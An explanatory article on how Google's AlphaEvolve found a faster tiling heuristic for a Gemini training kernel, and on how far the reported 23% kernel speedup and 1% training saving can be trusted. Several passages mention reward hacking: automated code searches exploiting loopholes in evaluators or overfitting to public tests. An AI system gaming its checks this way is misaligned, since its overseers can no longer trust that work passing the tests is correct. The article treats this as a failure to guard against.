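# AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini training kernel, and how deployed speedups compare with benchmark speedups as evidence

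## Kernels, tiling and AlphaEvolve's search

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini language models to search for better programs, had found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini itself. According to the announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google's own measurements showed that the code for this multiplication ran 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The accompanying white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), adds that Google has put the change into production.

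### Why the chip spends its time on matrix multiplication

The code is part of a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. The chip is a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's accelerator for machine learning. Gemini's engineers build the model in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for such chips. They write kernels that need hand-tuning in Pallas, an extension of JAX that lets them control how data moves through the chip.

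A language model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. To process text, it turns each fragment (a token) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Training runs this process, compares the output with the real text, and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes more matrix multiplications. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Google DeepMind engineers published in 2025, describes a deep learning model as effectively "a bunch of matrix multiplications". The other steps take little computation by comparison because they use each number only a few times, whereas multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations.

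Published measurements fit this picture, though none of those cited here comes from Gemini's training. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) reports that matrix multiplication took up to 60% of the running time on GPUs (graphics processors, the other common accelerator). Mamba is a different design from the transformer behind most language models. For models answering queries, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) attributes more than 85% of the time to the five busiest kernels, among which dense matrix multiplication dominates.

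A program's speed depends on how quickly numbers reach the arithmetic units, as well as on the arithmetic itself. A TPU keeps the model's weights in a large main memory and has a much smaller, much faster memory next to the unit that multiplies. The TPU v5e can perform about 197 trillion operations a second, but its main memory delivers only about 0.82 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore has to perform at least 240 or so operations for every byte it moves from main memory to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity.

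Whether a multiplication reaches that threshold depends on its dimensions. Multiplying a batch of 64 tokens by a weight table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes about 8.6 billion operations, which a v5e at full speed would finish in 44 microseconds. At two bytes a number, fetching the inputs and writing back the result moves about 136 million bytes, which takes 166 microseconds. Even if the chip copies and computes at the same time, its arithmetic units sit idle for nearly three quarters of the run. With 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the copying, roughly 700 microseconds against 205, because the chip uses each weight it fetches for more tokens.

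Newer chips have the same problem at a larger scale. Google's Ironwood TPU has 192 gigabytes of main memory and can read 7.38 trillion bytes a second from it. That memory can still be the bottleneck when a program uses it inefficiently, according to *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*.

These calculations assume that the chip fetches each number exactly once. With large matrices it can't, because the fast memory is too small to hold them. Tiling splits the multiplication into blocks, or tiles, that do fit. The chip copies in one tile from each input matrix, multiplies the two, adds the product to a running total for one output tile, and moves on to the next pair. Each input tile contributes to many output tiles, so the chip loads the same numbers several times, and the tile sizes determine how many. Larger tiles mean fewer reloads but take up more of the fast memory,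 part of which has to hold the next tile, since a good kernel copies that one in while it multiplies the current one. Tiles that overhang the edge of the matrix can also waste time. The GPU method in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) fills them out with zeros, which take as long to multiply as any other numbers.

The best tile sizes depend on the input shape (the dimensions of the matrices) and the chip, and they are hard to calculate. *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a user guide for MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, recommends running the kernel with many tile sizes and choosing among them by measurement, which engineers call autotuning. The alternative is a tiling heuristic, a short piece of code that picks tile sizes from the input shape without trying them all. Google's engineers had written one by hand, and they used AlphaEvolve to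 search for a better one.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies, tests them, and builds the next round from the better ones. Programmers have used this method for decades, but they had to write the rules for altering code by hand, and good rules are hard to devise. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to make the changes instead. Its predecessor FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, did the same on a smaller scale. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, drew millions of samples from small models, and needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one CPU. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files and needs only thousands of samples. It can also run its tests for hours on accelerators, which is the difference that matters most for tuning a TPU kernel.

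A run begins with a file of working code. An engineer places a comment before and after each block that the system may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. The engineer also supplies an evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores, with higher meaning better. The starting code has to be complete, but it can be crude. Novikov and colleagues allow even one-line functions that return a constant.

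The cycle then starts with a component called the prompt sampler, which draws earlier programs from a database. It picks one program to improve, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. It combines them into a prompt with their scores, instructions on how to propose a change, and any background the user has attached, such as equations, code or a research paper. Some of the wording can vary at random so that the prompts differ. A language model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

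The prompt goes to one of two models, which in the 2025 work were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is quick and produces many candidates, while Pro is slower but occasionally makes a much better suggestion. The model usually answers with a set of edits, each giving the exact lines to find and the lines to replace them with. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows a version that labels 86.2% of images correctly and an older one that managed 79.6%. The model proposes a deeper network, with six blocks instead of three, and a different routine for adjusting the weights. It gives its reasons in a few sentences, but the changes have not yet been tested.

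AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent program, and the evaluator runs the resulting child program and scores it. Testing may take only seconds, but Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible if many machines share the work. Users can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that broken or slow programs fail early, before the tests that need more computing.

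Promising child programs go into the database with their scores. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods that preserve variety, because a search that kept only the best program could easily get stuck on a design that no small edit improves. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, and island models let several populations develop separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to other TPU code, includes program length and code complexity among the traits that distinguish kinds of programs. The prompt sampler draws on the updated database for its next prompt, and the cycle repeats, with many prompts and tests in progress at once.

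Novikov and colleagues tested on two mathematical problems whether evolution adds anything beyond giving a strong model the same number of attempts at the original program. Feeding the model the same starting program every time produced worse results for the same amount of computing. Removing the background material from the prompts also made the results worse. Neither problem involved kernels, so how much each part contributed to the Gemini result is unknown.

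Experiments by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give some support to AlphaEvolve's mix of cheap and expensive models. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and on one of them they compared a strong model with a model that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. They also saw runs with only top models do worse than runs that sometimes used a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model's odd suggestions added variety. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not reach the best constructions.

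### What people supply

Google Cloud has sold AlphaEvolve as a generally available service since July 2026. Google provides the models, the database and the prompt sampler. The human work falls to the customer, who has to supply a starting program and an evaluator and run the evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Background knowledge goes into the description of the problem.

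That last item can matter a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set, and its results fell well short of the best known construction. They ran the experiment again, this time telling it only that sets of the better size existed. It made progress immediately and eventually matched the known size in several different ways. In their experience, a specialist in the subject always got much better results from the system than a non-specialist did.

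Accounts of how long the preparation takes differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues report that it takes, on average, at most a few hours per problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months adjusting their goals and discovering constraints they had not thought to write down. Both accounts can be true because setting up one run is quick, but working out what to ask for may take many runs.

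### Why the scoring has to be automatic

AlphaEvolve's search depends on an automated evaluator, and a person can't take its place. The payments company Klarna, a Google Cloud customer, tested nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes around the clock. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* says that AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each solution. For matters of taste, an expert can repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, and the user can fit a formula to those choices, but the formula must then score the candidates automatically. Novikov and colleagues accept the same limit and leave out any task that needs experiments by hand.

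Kernels suit the method well because a machine can measure their running time in moments. These measurements are noisy, so Google Cloud advises users to warm up the hardware before timing anything and to take the best of several runs.

The evaluator has to test correctness as well as speed, because the fastest program is one that does nothing. Google Cloud gives conflicting advice on how to score correctness. One page tells users to treat it as a gate, so that a wrong program gets a failing score however fast it runs. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead recommends partial credit, where a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8, because the score then rewards incremental progress. Partial credit may help the search, but the final program should still have to pass the gate. The gate also needs thorough tests, since the search will exploit a loophole in them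 as readily as a real improvement, a failure known as reward hacking.

### Four questions to ask of a speedup

A speedup is the running time of the old program, called the baseline, divided by the running time of the new one. A kernel that used to take 10 milliseconds and now takes 8 has a speedup of 1.25, or 25%. Readers of a published speedup often can't see the evaluator or the code, but four questions can help them judge how far to trust the number. The examples are invented.

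- Is the output still correct? A new matrix kernel runs 1.5 times as fast as the old one because it skips the incomplete tiles at the edges. Every matrix in the test set happens to divide evenly into tiles, so the kernel passes. On other matrices it leaves the last rows of the answer blank.
- Is the workload the one that matters? An engineer makes a kernel 40% faster on square matrices with 512 rows. The company's model almost never multiplies matrices of that shape, and on the long, thin ones that fill its working day the new kernel is no faster than the old. The monthly computing bill does not change.
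- Is the baseline the best available alternative? A program sorts a list twice as fast as a simple routine from a textbook. A free library that most programmers already use is four times as fast as that routine, so anyone who switches from the library to the new program doubles their waiting time.
- Who can repeat the measurement? A firm reports that its main computing job runs 30% faster, on chips that it does not sell, with code and data that it does not release. Its engineers timed the old version on a day when other jobs were slowing the machines down, and much of the gain comes from that. They haven't noticed, and nobody outside the firm is in a position to.

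## The tiling heuristic AlphaEvolve found for Gemini

The code that AlphaEvolve rewrote for Gemini only picks tile sizes. Arithmetic on a single multiplication shows how much can depend on that choice.

### Why no single tile size suits every shape

A kernel can multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by cutting both into square tiles of side b. To compute one tile of the output, the chip works along a row of tiles in the first matrix and down a column of tiles in the second, loading one pair at a time. It loads 4,096/b pairs, each containing 2b² numbers. The output has (4,096/b)² tiles, so the chip loads 2 × 4,096³/b numbers over the whole multiplication, and doubling b halves that total.

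With tiles of side 128, the chip loads about 1.07 billion numbers, or 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. Tiles of side 512 cut that to 0.54 gigabytes. On a TPU v5e, the loading would take about 2.6 milliseconds with the small tiles and 0.65 with the large ones, while the arithmetic takes 0.7 milliseconds either way. The chip would therefore spend most of its time waiting for data with the small tiles, but the large ones would just about keep it busy.

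Three 512 × 512 tiles of 16-bit numbers, one from each input and one for the output, need about 1.6 megabytes of fast memory. Fetching the next pair of input tiles in advance adds another megabyte. At 2,048 × 2,048, three tiles alone need 25 megabytes. The space available depends on the chip and on what else the program is keeping in fast memory at that moment.

If the matrices are slightly bigger, with 4,100 rows and columns, eight tiles of 512 cover only 4,096, so the kernel needs a ninth and pads each dimension to 4,608, about 12% more than the data requires. The padding applies to all three dimensions of the multiplication (the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, and the dimension they share), so the arithmetic grows by 42%. Seven tiles of 640 cover 4,480, which takes 8% less arithmetic than using tiles of 512. On the original matrices, which 512 divides exactly, tiles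 of 640 would add 31%.

Long, thin matrices need a different tile shape. A batch of 64 tokens gives a matrix with 64 rows, and if the kernel padded those to 512, the chip would do eight times as much work as necessary. Kernels therefore use rectangular tiles, with a separate size for each of the three dimensions. If each size can be any multiple of 128 up to 4,096, there are 32,768 combinations, including those that overflow the fast memory.

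Writing a heuristic for this choice requires knowing more than the sums above. Novikov and colleagues list the relevant factors as the sizes that the chip's multiplication unit handles best, the chip's memory capacity, the memory that neighbouring operations need, any operations that the compiler has merged into the kernel, and the compiler's quirks.

### The experiment

Kernel engineers usually either autotune or write a heuristic by hand, and Novikov and colleagues see drawbacks in both. Autotuning interrupts research because engineers have to repeat it whenever an input shape changes. Writing a good heuristic takes so much specialist knowledge that it delays work on new chips. The team still preferred a heuristic because it works on any input shape without retuning.

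The team automatically collected input shapes from real uses of the kernel at Google and used half of them in the search. AlphaEvolve proposed new versions of the heuristic to minimize the kernel's running time, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with the tile sizes each version chose. The team held out the other half of the shapes to test whether the finished heuristic generalized.

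The new heuristic beat Google's expert-written one by an average of 23%. A speedup ratio of 1.23 shortens a 100-microsecond run to about 81 microseconds.

Novikov and colleagues report the 23% speedup as an average "across all kernels" and do not say how much it varied. The average would also be 23% if nine shapes gained 30% and one lost 40%. The paper does not give separate results for the half of the shapes used in the search and the half held out, so readers can't tell whether the speedup differed between them.

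Google's two accounts differ on how much engineering time AlphaEvolve saved. According to the white paper, days of automated experiments replaced "several months of dedicated engineering effort". In the announcement post, published the same week, Novikov and colleagues wrote that the experiments replaced weeks of work. Both figures may be loose estimates, since neither account describes a timed comparison.

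Several other details are missing:

- The code. Novikov and colleagues print neither the new heuristic nor the old one, although the same white paper shows in full the seven-line rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres.
- The number and range of the shapes. Thousands of varied shapes would make the held-out half a demanding test. A few dozen that differed only in batch size would make it an easy one, because each held-out shape would have a near-copy in the search.
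- The generation of TPU. The best tile sizes change with the chip, so the gain on one generation may not carry over to the next.
- The cost of the search. Without the number of candidates or the TPU hours, outsiders can't weigh the engineers' time against the computing that replaced it.

### What stays the same when the tiles change

AlphaEvolve could change the tile sizes but not the multiplication itself. Each number in the output is a sum of products (4,096 in the example above). Every tiling computes the same products and adds each one once, in batches of different sizes. Novikov and colleagues therefore describe the kernel as correct by construction. A poor heuristic can make the kernel slow or require more fast memory than the chip has, but no heuristic can gain speed by skipping part of the work, which would be the most obvious form of reward hacking.

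Other Google work with AlphaEvolve relies on the same safeguard. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write heuristics for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. One heuristic decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which is called inlining. The compiler runs the heuristic only after checking that the replacement is legal, so a bad decision can make the program larger than necessary but not incorrect.

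The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct for every tile size the heuristic might return. Suppose the kernel has a bug in handling incomplete tiles that appears only at a size the old heuristic never returned. If a new heuristic returned that size, the kernel would produce wrong answers even though the heuristic itself had no error. Novikov and colleagues do not describe a separate test of the kernel's output for this experiment.

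Small numerical differences can also remain, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Tile sizes determine how the kernel groups its additions, so a new tiling can change the last digits of the output.

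*CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that autotunes training jobs across Google's TPUs, reports that these differences are harmless in most models. The tuner checks that the output of each new setting stays within set limits of the default setting's output. Some problems still pass this check. In one case, a single change of tile size reduced a model's accuracy by 2%, and four such changes together reduced it by 20%, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Some errors appear only with particular input values, which the tuner doesn't have, so only tests of the whole model can catch them.

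Google's model builders have opted about 20% of training work, measured in chip time, out of the daily tuning. Cano and colleagues say the main reason is concern about numerical stability. The Gemini team adopted the new tiling in production, which suggests that they found no serious damage, but the white paper does not report numerical error or model quality before and after the change.

### How strong the baseline was

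The 23% speedup is relative to the experts' older heuristic, not to autotuning for each shape. Autotuning sets an upper limit because it tries every tile size, so no heuristic choosing from the same sizes can beat it, apart from timing noise. The result therefore shows that the kernel could run much faster than it did with the experts' heuristic. How close AlphaEvolve's heuristic comes to the limit is unknown.

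Google had worked on TPU tile sizes for years before AlphaEvolve. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020) describes how XLA, the compiler that prepares JAX programs for TPUs, chose tiles at the time. XLA listed every valid tile size for a kernel and estimated the running time of each with a hand-tuned formula. The formula took the longer of the chip's estimated copying and calculating times, much like the estimate for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices above. Engineers had to keep adjusting it as the compiler changed and do more work on it for each new generation of chips.

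An autotuner could replace the formula with real timings, but a kernel had from 2 to 500,000 valid tile sizes, and each trial required compiling and running the code. The autotuner also searched over ways of merging operations. It made some production models run up to 25% faster than they did with the compiler's default settings.

To save time on the chips, Kaufman and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which tile sizes would be fast. Their data consisted of 25 million timings from 104 programs. On randomly selected test programs, the network's choices were on average 3.7% slower than the best tile sizes, compared with 6.1% for the formula. On a harder test, built from programs that looked unlike the training ones, the formula did better. Its choices were 2.3% slower than the best, compared with 6.3% for the network.

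By 2023 Google was autotuning tile sizes every day for the most heavily used kernels on its TPUs. *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports that this saved about 2% of all TPU computing time. A learned model chose the most promising sizes and the tuner timed only those, which cut the search time about twentyfold. The paper also introduced a public dataset of timings, with an average of about 1,800 tile settings per kernel. When the best baseline model picked ten settings per kernel from this dataset, the fastest of the ten was on average within 3% of the best setting.

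CATWILD, the current system, grew out of an autotuner that Ilbeyi, Roune and colleagues (2021) presented in *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers*. They objected that earlier methods had to cut a program into pieces before searching, which limited what the search could find. CATWILD tunes whole programs as well as single operations. It runs for 12 hours a day on thousands of programs and tens of thousands of operations, covering jobs that make up about 70% of Google's TPU training time. Cano and colleagues report that new tile sizes make the operations 10% to 25% faster on average than the compiler's defaults. Tile sizes account for about a fifth of the total saving, and compiler settings that affect the whole program account for the rest.

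AlphaEvolve's 23% gain falls within the range that ordinary autotuning has achieved on other operations at Google. The comparison is loose because the operations differ, and because CATWILD improved on the compiler's choices while AlphaEvolve improved on an expert's. Still, a gain of this size doesn't by itself show that AlphaEvolve found something an autotuner would have missed.

CATWILD also weakens the complaint that autotuning interrupts research, because it tunes in the background and the compiler looks up the stored result when the same operation comes up again. But tuned settings for new shapes take time to arrive. Those that Google builds into users' programs take one to three weeks, or longer, and those that a job fetches while running take two or three days. Until then the job runs with the defaults, whereas a heuristic can give settings for a new shape immediately. The Gemini kernel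 may also have been a poor fit for CATWILD because it is written in Pallas, and Cano and colleagues list Pallas kernels among the programs whose speed is hard for their predictor to estimate.

The fair baseline therefore depends on the use. A researcher who tries a new model design every day needs good tile sizes for shapes that nobody has tuned, so the old heuristic is the natural comparison. A large training run repeats the same shapes for weeks, so engineers could time every tile size once at the start. For that run, the useful figure would be the new heuristic's gain over autotuned tiles, which can't exceed zero except through measurement noise.

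Some hand-written heuristics leave much less room for improvement than the one in the Gemini kernel. Chen and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write an inlining heuristic to make programs faster, and compared it with the one in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler that engineers have refined for decades. The search started from a rule that never inlined anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best result was 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic, and with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro it was equally fast. AlphaEvolve beat LLVM's heuristic, by 0.61%, only after the team restarted Gemini 3 Pro from the best earlier attempt. Engineers have had far less time to refine kernel heuristics for recent chips, which may explain much of the difference between this 0.61% gain and the 23% gain on the Gemini kernel.

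### Whether a simpler search would have done as well

AlphaEvolve's designers tested its components only on mathematical problems, and studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that the tiling problem needed every component.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. One generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, prompting the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Because AlphaEvolve's code is closed, the paper compares these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

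Working in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and separate requests did so on four. Working in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four, probably with a smaller budget and less expert advice. But AlphaEvolve did better on a problem that asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, and none of the other methods got beyond 438.

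How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve and both plain methods improved a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, as AlphaEvolve had. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so the programs could explore a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with expert hints and in one of three without them.

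By this standard, the tiling task was narrow. People had fixed the kernel and chosen the shapes, and a candidate program could only return tile sizes. No search method can beat a heuristic that returns the fastest tile size for every shape. A plain search has a fair chance of coming close to that limit in such a confined space, though the mathematical problems are too different from kernel timing to show whether it would.

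Part of the work may not need a language model. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, classified the edits that models made in 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, not including AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit adjusted a number in the program. The team then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results so far. With 24 trials per program, the tuned version matched or beat the best program of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. Edits that changed a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score.

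A tiling heuristic probably contains many numbers like this, such as the row count below which it switches to shorter tiles or the share of fast memory it leaves free. An ordinary tuner could set them once a person or a model had written the logic around them.

Chen and colleagues tested this division of labour with AlphaEvolve itself. In Magellan, AlphaEvolve writes the logic of a heuristic and marks the numbers as adjustable, and a separate autotuner sets them. For inlining to reduce program size, AlphaEvolve alone took a day and a half to beat LLVM's heuristic by 5.23%. With the autotuner, it passed 5% in about five hours. The share of candidates that failed fell from over 65% to 13%, because the autotuner could try many numbers on logic that already compiled.

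Magellan is the closest published parallel to the Gemini experiment, since it uses the same system to write the same kind of code at the same company. Magellan credits AlphaEvolve with the logic of the new inlining heuristic, which has 143 lines to LLVM's 2,115. Part of the new heuristic's advantage comes from a strategy that LLVM's lacks, which is to readily inline functions that the program calls only once so that the original copy can be removed. But the results also suggest that a language model is an inefficient way to choose the numbers in a heuristic. Novikov and colleagues do not mention a separate tuner for these numbers in the tiling search.

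An even simpler alternative would use no language model. Engineers could autotune every shape in the search half, record the best tile sizes, and give each new shape the sizes of its nearest recorded neighbour. Timings released by Phothilimthana and colleagues suggest that ten well-chosen trials per shape might be enough. If this lookup table came within a few percent of AlphaEvolve's heuristic on the held-out shapes, most of the 23% speedup would come from measuring real shapes on real chips, and little from evolution. The white paper does not include this comparison.

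### How well the gain carries over to new shapes

A search that tries thousands of candidates will tend to pick one that suits its test cases unusually well. Pelleriti and colleagues checked for this on programming contest problems with public and private tests. The searches had used the public tests. The private tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they tried, meaning that their gains came partly from peculiarities of the public tests. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points in the private scoring, while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many despite a better public score.

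Noise causes a related error. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that search for ways to combine several language model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches evaluated each design only three times before choosing. When the team evaluated the winners ten times, their scores dropped, and all of them did worse on the test problems than a simple majority vote among the model's answers. Kernel timings are probably steadier than that, but they vary, and the winner of a long search is likely to owe a little of its measured speed to luck. Timing it again on held-out shapes gives a fair figure, provided the published average comes from those shapes alone.

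Testing on the held-out half of Google's shapes guards against a heuristic that only memorises the shapes used in the search. It is weaker evidence of how the heuristic would perform on new kinds of shapes, because both halves came from the same users and presumably the same period. This difference mattered for Kaufman and colleagues, whose neural network won on randomly chosen programs but lost on unfamiliar ones.

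Other work with AlphaEvolve has used stricter tests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. All the test sets differed in kind from the data used for training and selection, and some contained much longer texts. One of AlphaEvolve's designs still beat the earlier ones.

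Chen and colleagues tested their inlining heuristic on four consecutive monthly versions of the same software, and it reduced the program's size by 5.75% to 5.95% each time. On more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, slightly better than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used for inlining. Compact heuristics can therefore work well on code that wasn't used in the search. The equivalent test for the Gemini kernel would compare the new tile sizes with the old heuristic's on each shape from a later model, or from one that a different team was training.

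## From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

A training run involves much more than this one kernel, so making the kernel 23% faster shortened the run by only 1%. Google has not published the kernel's share of Gemini's training time, but these two figures allow a rough estimate.

### The kernel's share of a training run

The estimate uses Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work inspired in the 1960s. Suppose a training run takes time T, and the kernel accounts for a share f of it. Once the kernel runs s times as fast, its part shrinks from fT to fT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − f)T. The run is shorter by fT − fT/s, so as a fraction of the whole:

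saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the bracket is 0.187, so the kernel takes 18.7% less time. A saving of 0.01 gives f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. On a run that goes around the clock, the chips would have spent about 77 minutes a day on this kernel with the old tile sizes and about 63 with the new ones.

If Google's "23% speedup" meant 23% less running time, the kernel's share, f, would be 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Rounding matters more, because a saving reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts f between 2.7% and 8%.

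The formula also needs an average that accounts for how much time the kernel spends on each shape. Suppose it spends 90% of its time on one shape, which now runs 10% faster, and the rest on another, which runs 36% faster. The plain average of the two speedups is 23%, but the kernel's total running time falls by only 11%. The kernel would then have to account for about 9% of training time to produce a 1% saving. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they weighted their average.

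Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. In a large training run, chips exchange results while they calculate, and a chip that finishes its multiplication early may wait longer for other chips. If some of the kernel's gain was lost to this waiting, the kernel's true share of training time is above 5.3%.

Even 9% looks low for a model that consists mostly of matrix multiplications. If the kernel had taken up 60% of training time, for example, the same speedup would have saved 11%. The most likely explanation is that Gemini's other multiplications run through other kernels or compiler-generated code.

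The kernel's share of training time limits how much more a faster kernel can save. If the kernel took no time, training would be 5.3% shorter than under the old heuristic, and Google has already saved one percentage point of that. The kernel now takes up about 4.4% of the shortened run. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8% of that run, and a kernel ten times as fast would save about 4%.

### What 1% is worth

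Cutting training time by 1% would make a 90-day run finish about 22 hours sooner. Novikov and colleagues don't give the saving in dollars, but a 1% saving on $100 million of training would be $1 million.

The cost of training a Gemini model is much harder to estimate, partly because it may or may not include the experiments and failed runs that precede the final one. Google also designs its own chips, so it could count either what they cost to make and run or what a cloud customer would pay to rent them. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. That sum also covers serving users and cloud customers, and equipment that will last for years. If 5% of it went to training Gemini, a 1% saving on training would be worth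 about $100 million. The 5% is an invented figure, and the true share could easily be several times larger or smaller.

Google probably uses the time the kernel saves for more training or more experiments, rather than to spend less on computing. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the whole industry is short of computing power, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI*. He also said that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that frontier AI research has enough.

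The search almost certainly used less computing time than it saved. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days would use 900,000 chip-days. Saving 1% of that would free 9,000 chip-days, while a search on 100 chips for a week would use 700. Later runs with the same kernel would save time without another search, as long as the heuristic still suited their shapes and chips. Novikov and colleagues say the code in all their infrastructure projects runs repeatedly for so long that even small improvements are valuable.

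The kernel's 1% saving is respectable but not outstanding compared with Google's other efficiency work. By 2023, daily autotuning of tile sizes was saving about 2% of all TPU computing time. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in all Google's data centres, capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The kernel's 1% applies only to Gemini's training. It would free as much capacity as the scheduling rule only if that training used more than 70% of Google's computing. But an hour on a TPU is worth more than an hour on an ordinary server, so the gap in value may be narrower.

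Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, it drops by 1% in ln(1/0.99)/ln(3) of a year, so the kernel's 1% saving equals about three days of progress. The exact rate is uncertain, but the result is still only about five days if the requirement halves each year, and about a day and a half if it falls to a tenth. The kernel's saving adds to this progress because better methods mostly reduce the number of operations, while the new tile sizes make the same operations run faster.

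Savings of 1% compound, so 69 of them would halve the training time (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). They would have to come from many different places, though. A run has room for only about 19 kernels that each take up 5.3% of the time, and speeding up all of them by 23% would shorten training by 18.7%. To halve the training time this way, engineers would need more than three rounds of speeding up every part of the run by 23%, and each round would probably be harder than the last.

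### Whether Gemini improved itself

Novikov and colleagues call the deployment "a novel instance" of Gemini optimising its own training process. Elsewhere in the white paper, however, they describe the gains as moderate and say the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

"Its own" is a loose description, because the Gemini 2.0 models that proposed the code had already finished training. The faster kernel could only help Gemini models that Google trained afterwards. The relevant idea is therefore recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building AI.

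How well the kernel fits the idea of recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Playtech's September 2026 article *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* uses a broad one, which includes models that help researchers write code, design experiments or find algorithms that speed up work on the next model, even if they don't rewrite their own code or weights. The article lists AlphaEvolve among the Google projects moving toward recursive self-improvement and cites the 23% and 1% figures. *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, also treats the kernel as a precedent for it at Google.

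A broad definition of self-improvement includes a lot of older work. In 2020, Google researchers trained a neural network to choose tile sizes for TPUs, and those chips trained other neural networks. Few people would call that self-improvement, because the network could only predict running times, and faster TPUs did not improve its predictions. Gemini is a general model, so a better Gemini might also be better at optimizing kernels. The AlphaEvolve result differs meaningfully from ordinary tuning only if that happens.

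There is decent support for one link in the chain, that AlphaEvolve does better with a better language model. Novikov and colleagues found this, and in later compiler experiments AlphaEvolve wrote a better inlining heuristic with Gemini 3 Pro than with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other link, from a faster kernel to a better model, is weak. Google can use a 1% saving to finish training a model about a day sooner or to train it on roughly 1% more data, and neither would make the model noticeably better at writing heuristics. A loop accelerates only if each gain leads to another at least as large. If each gain led to one half its size, a first gain of 1% would be followed by 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total would never exceed 2%. For this kernel alone, the follow-on gain is probably close to zero.

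The result also looks more like tuning than research, because the task was narrow and the speedup was ordinary in size. Success on a problem that a machine can score is poor evidence of success in the parts of AI research where nobody can write an automatic test.

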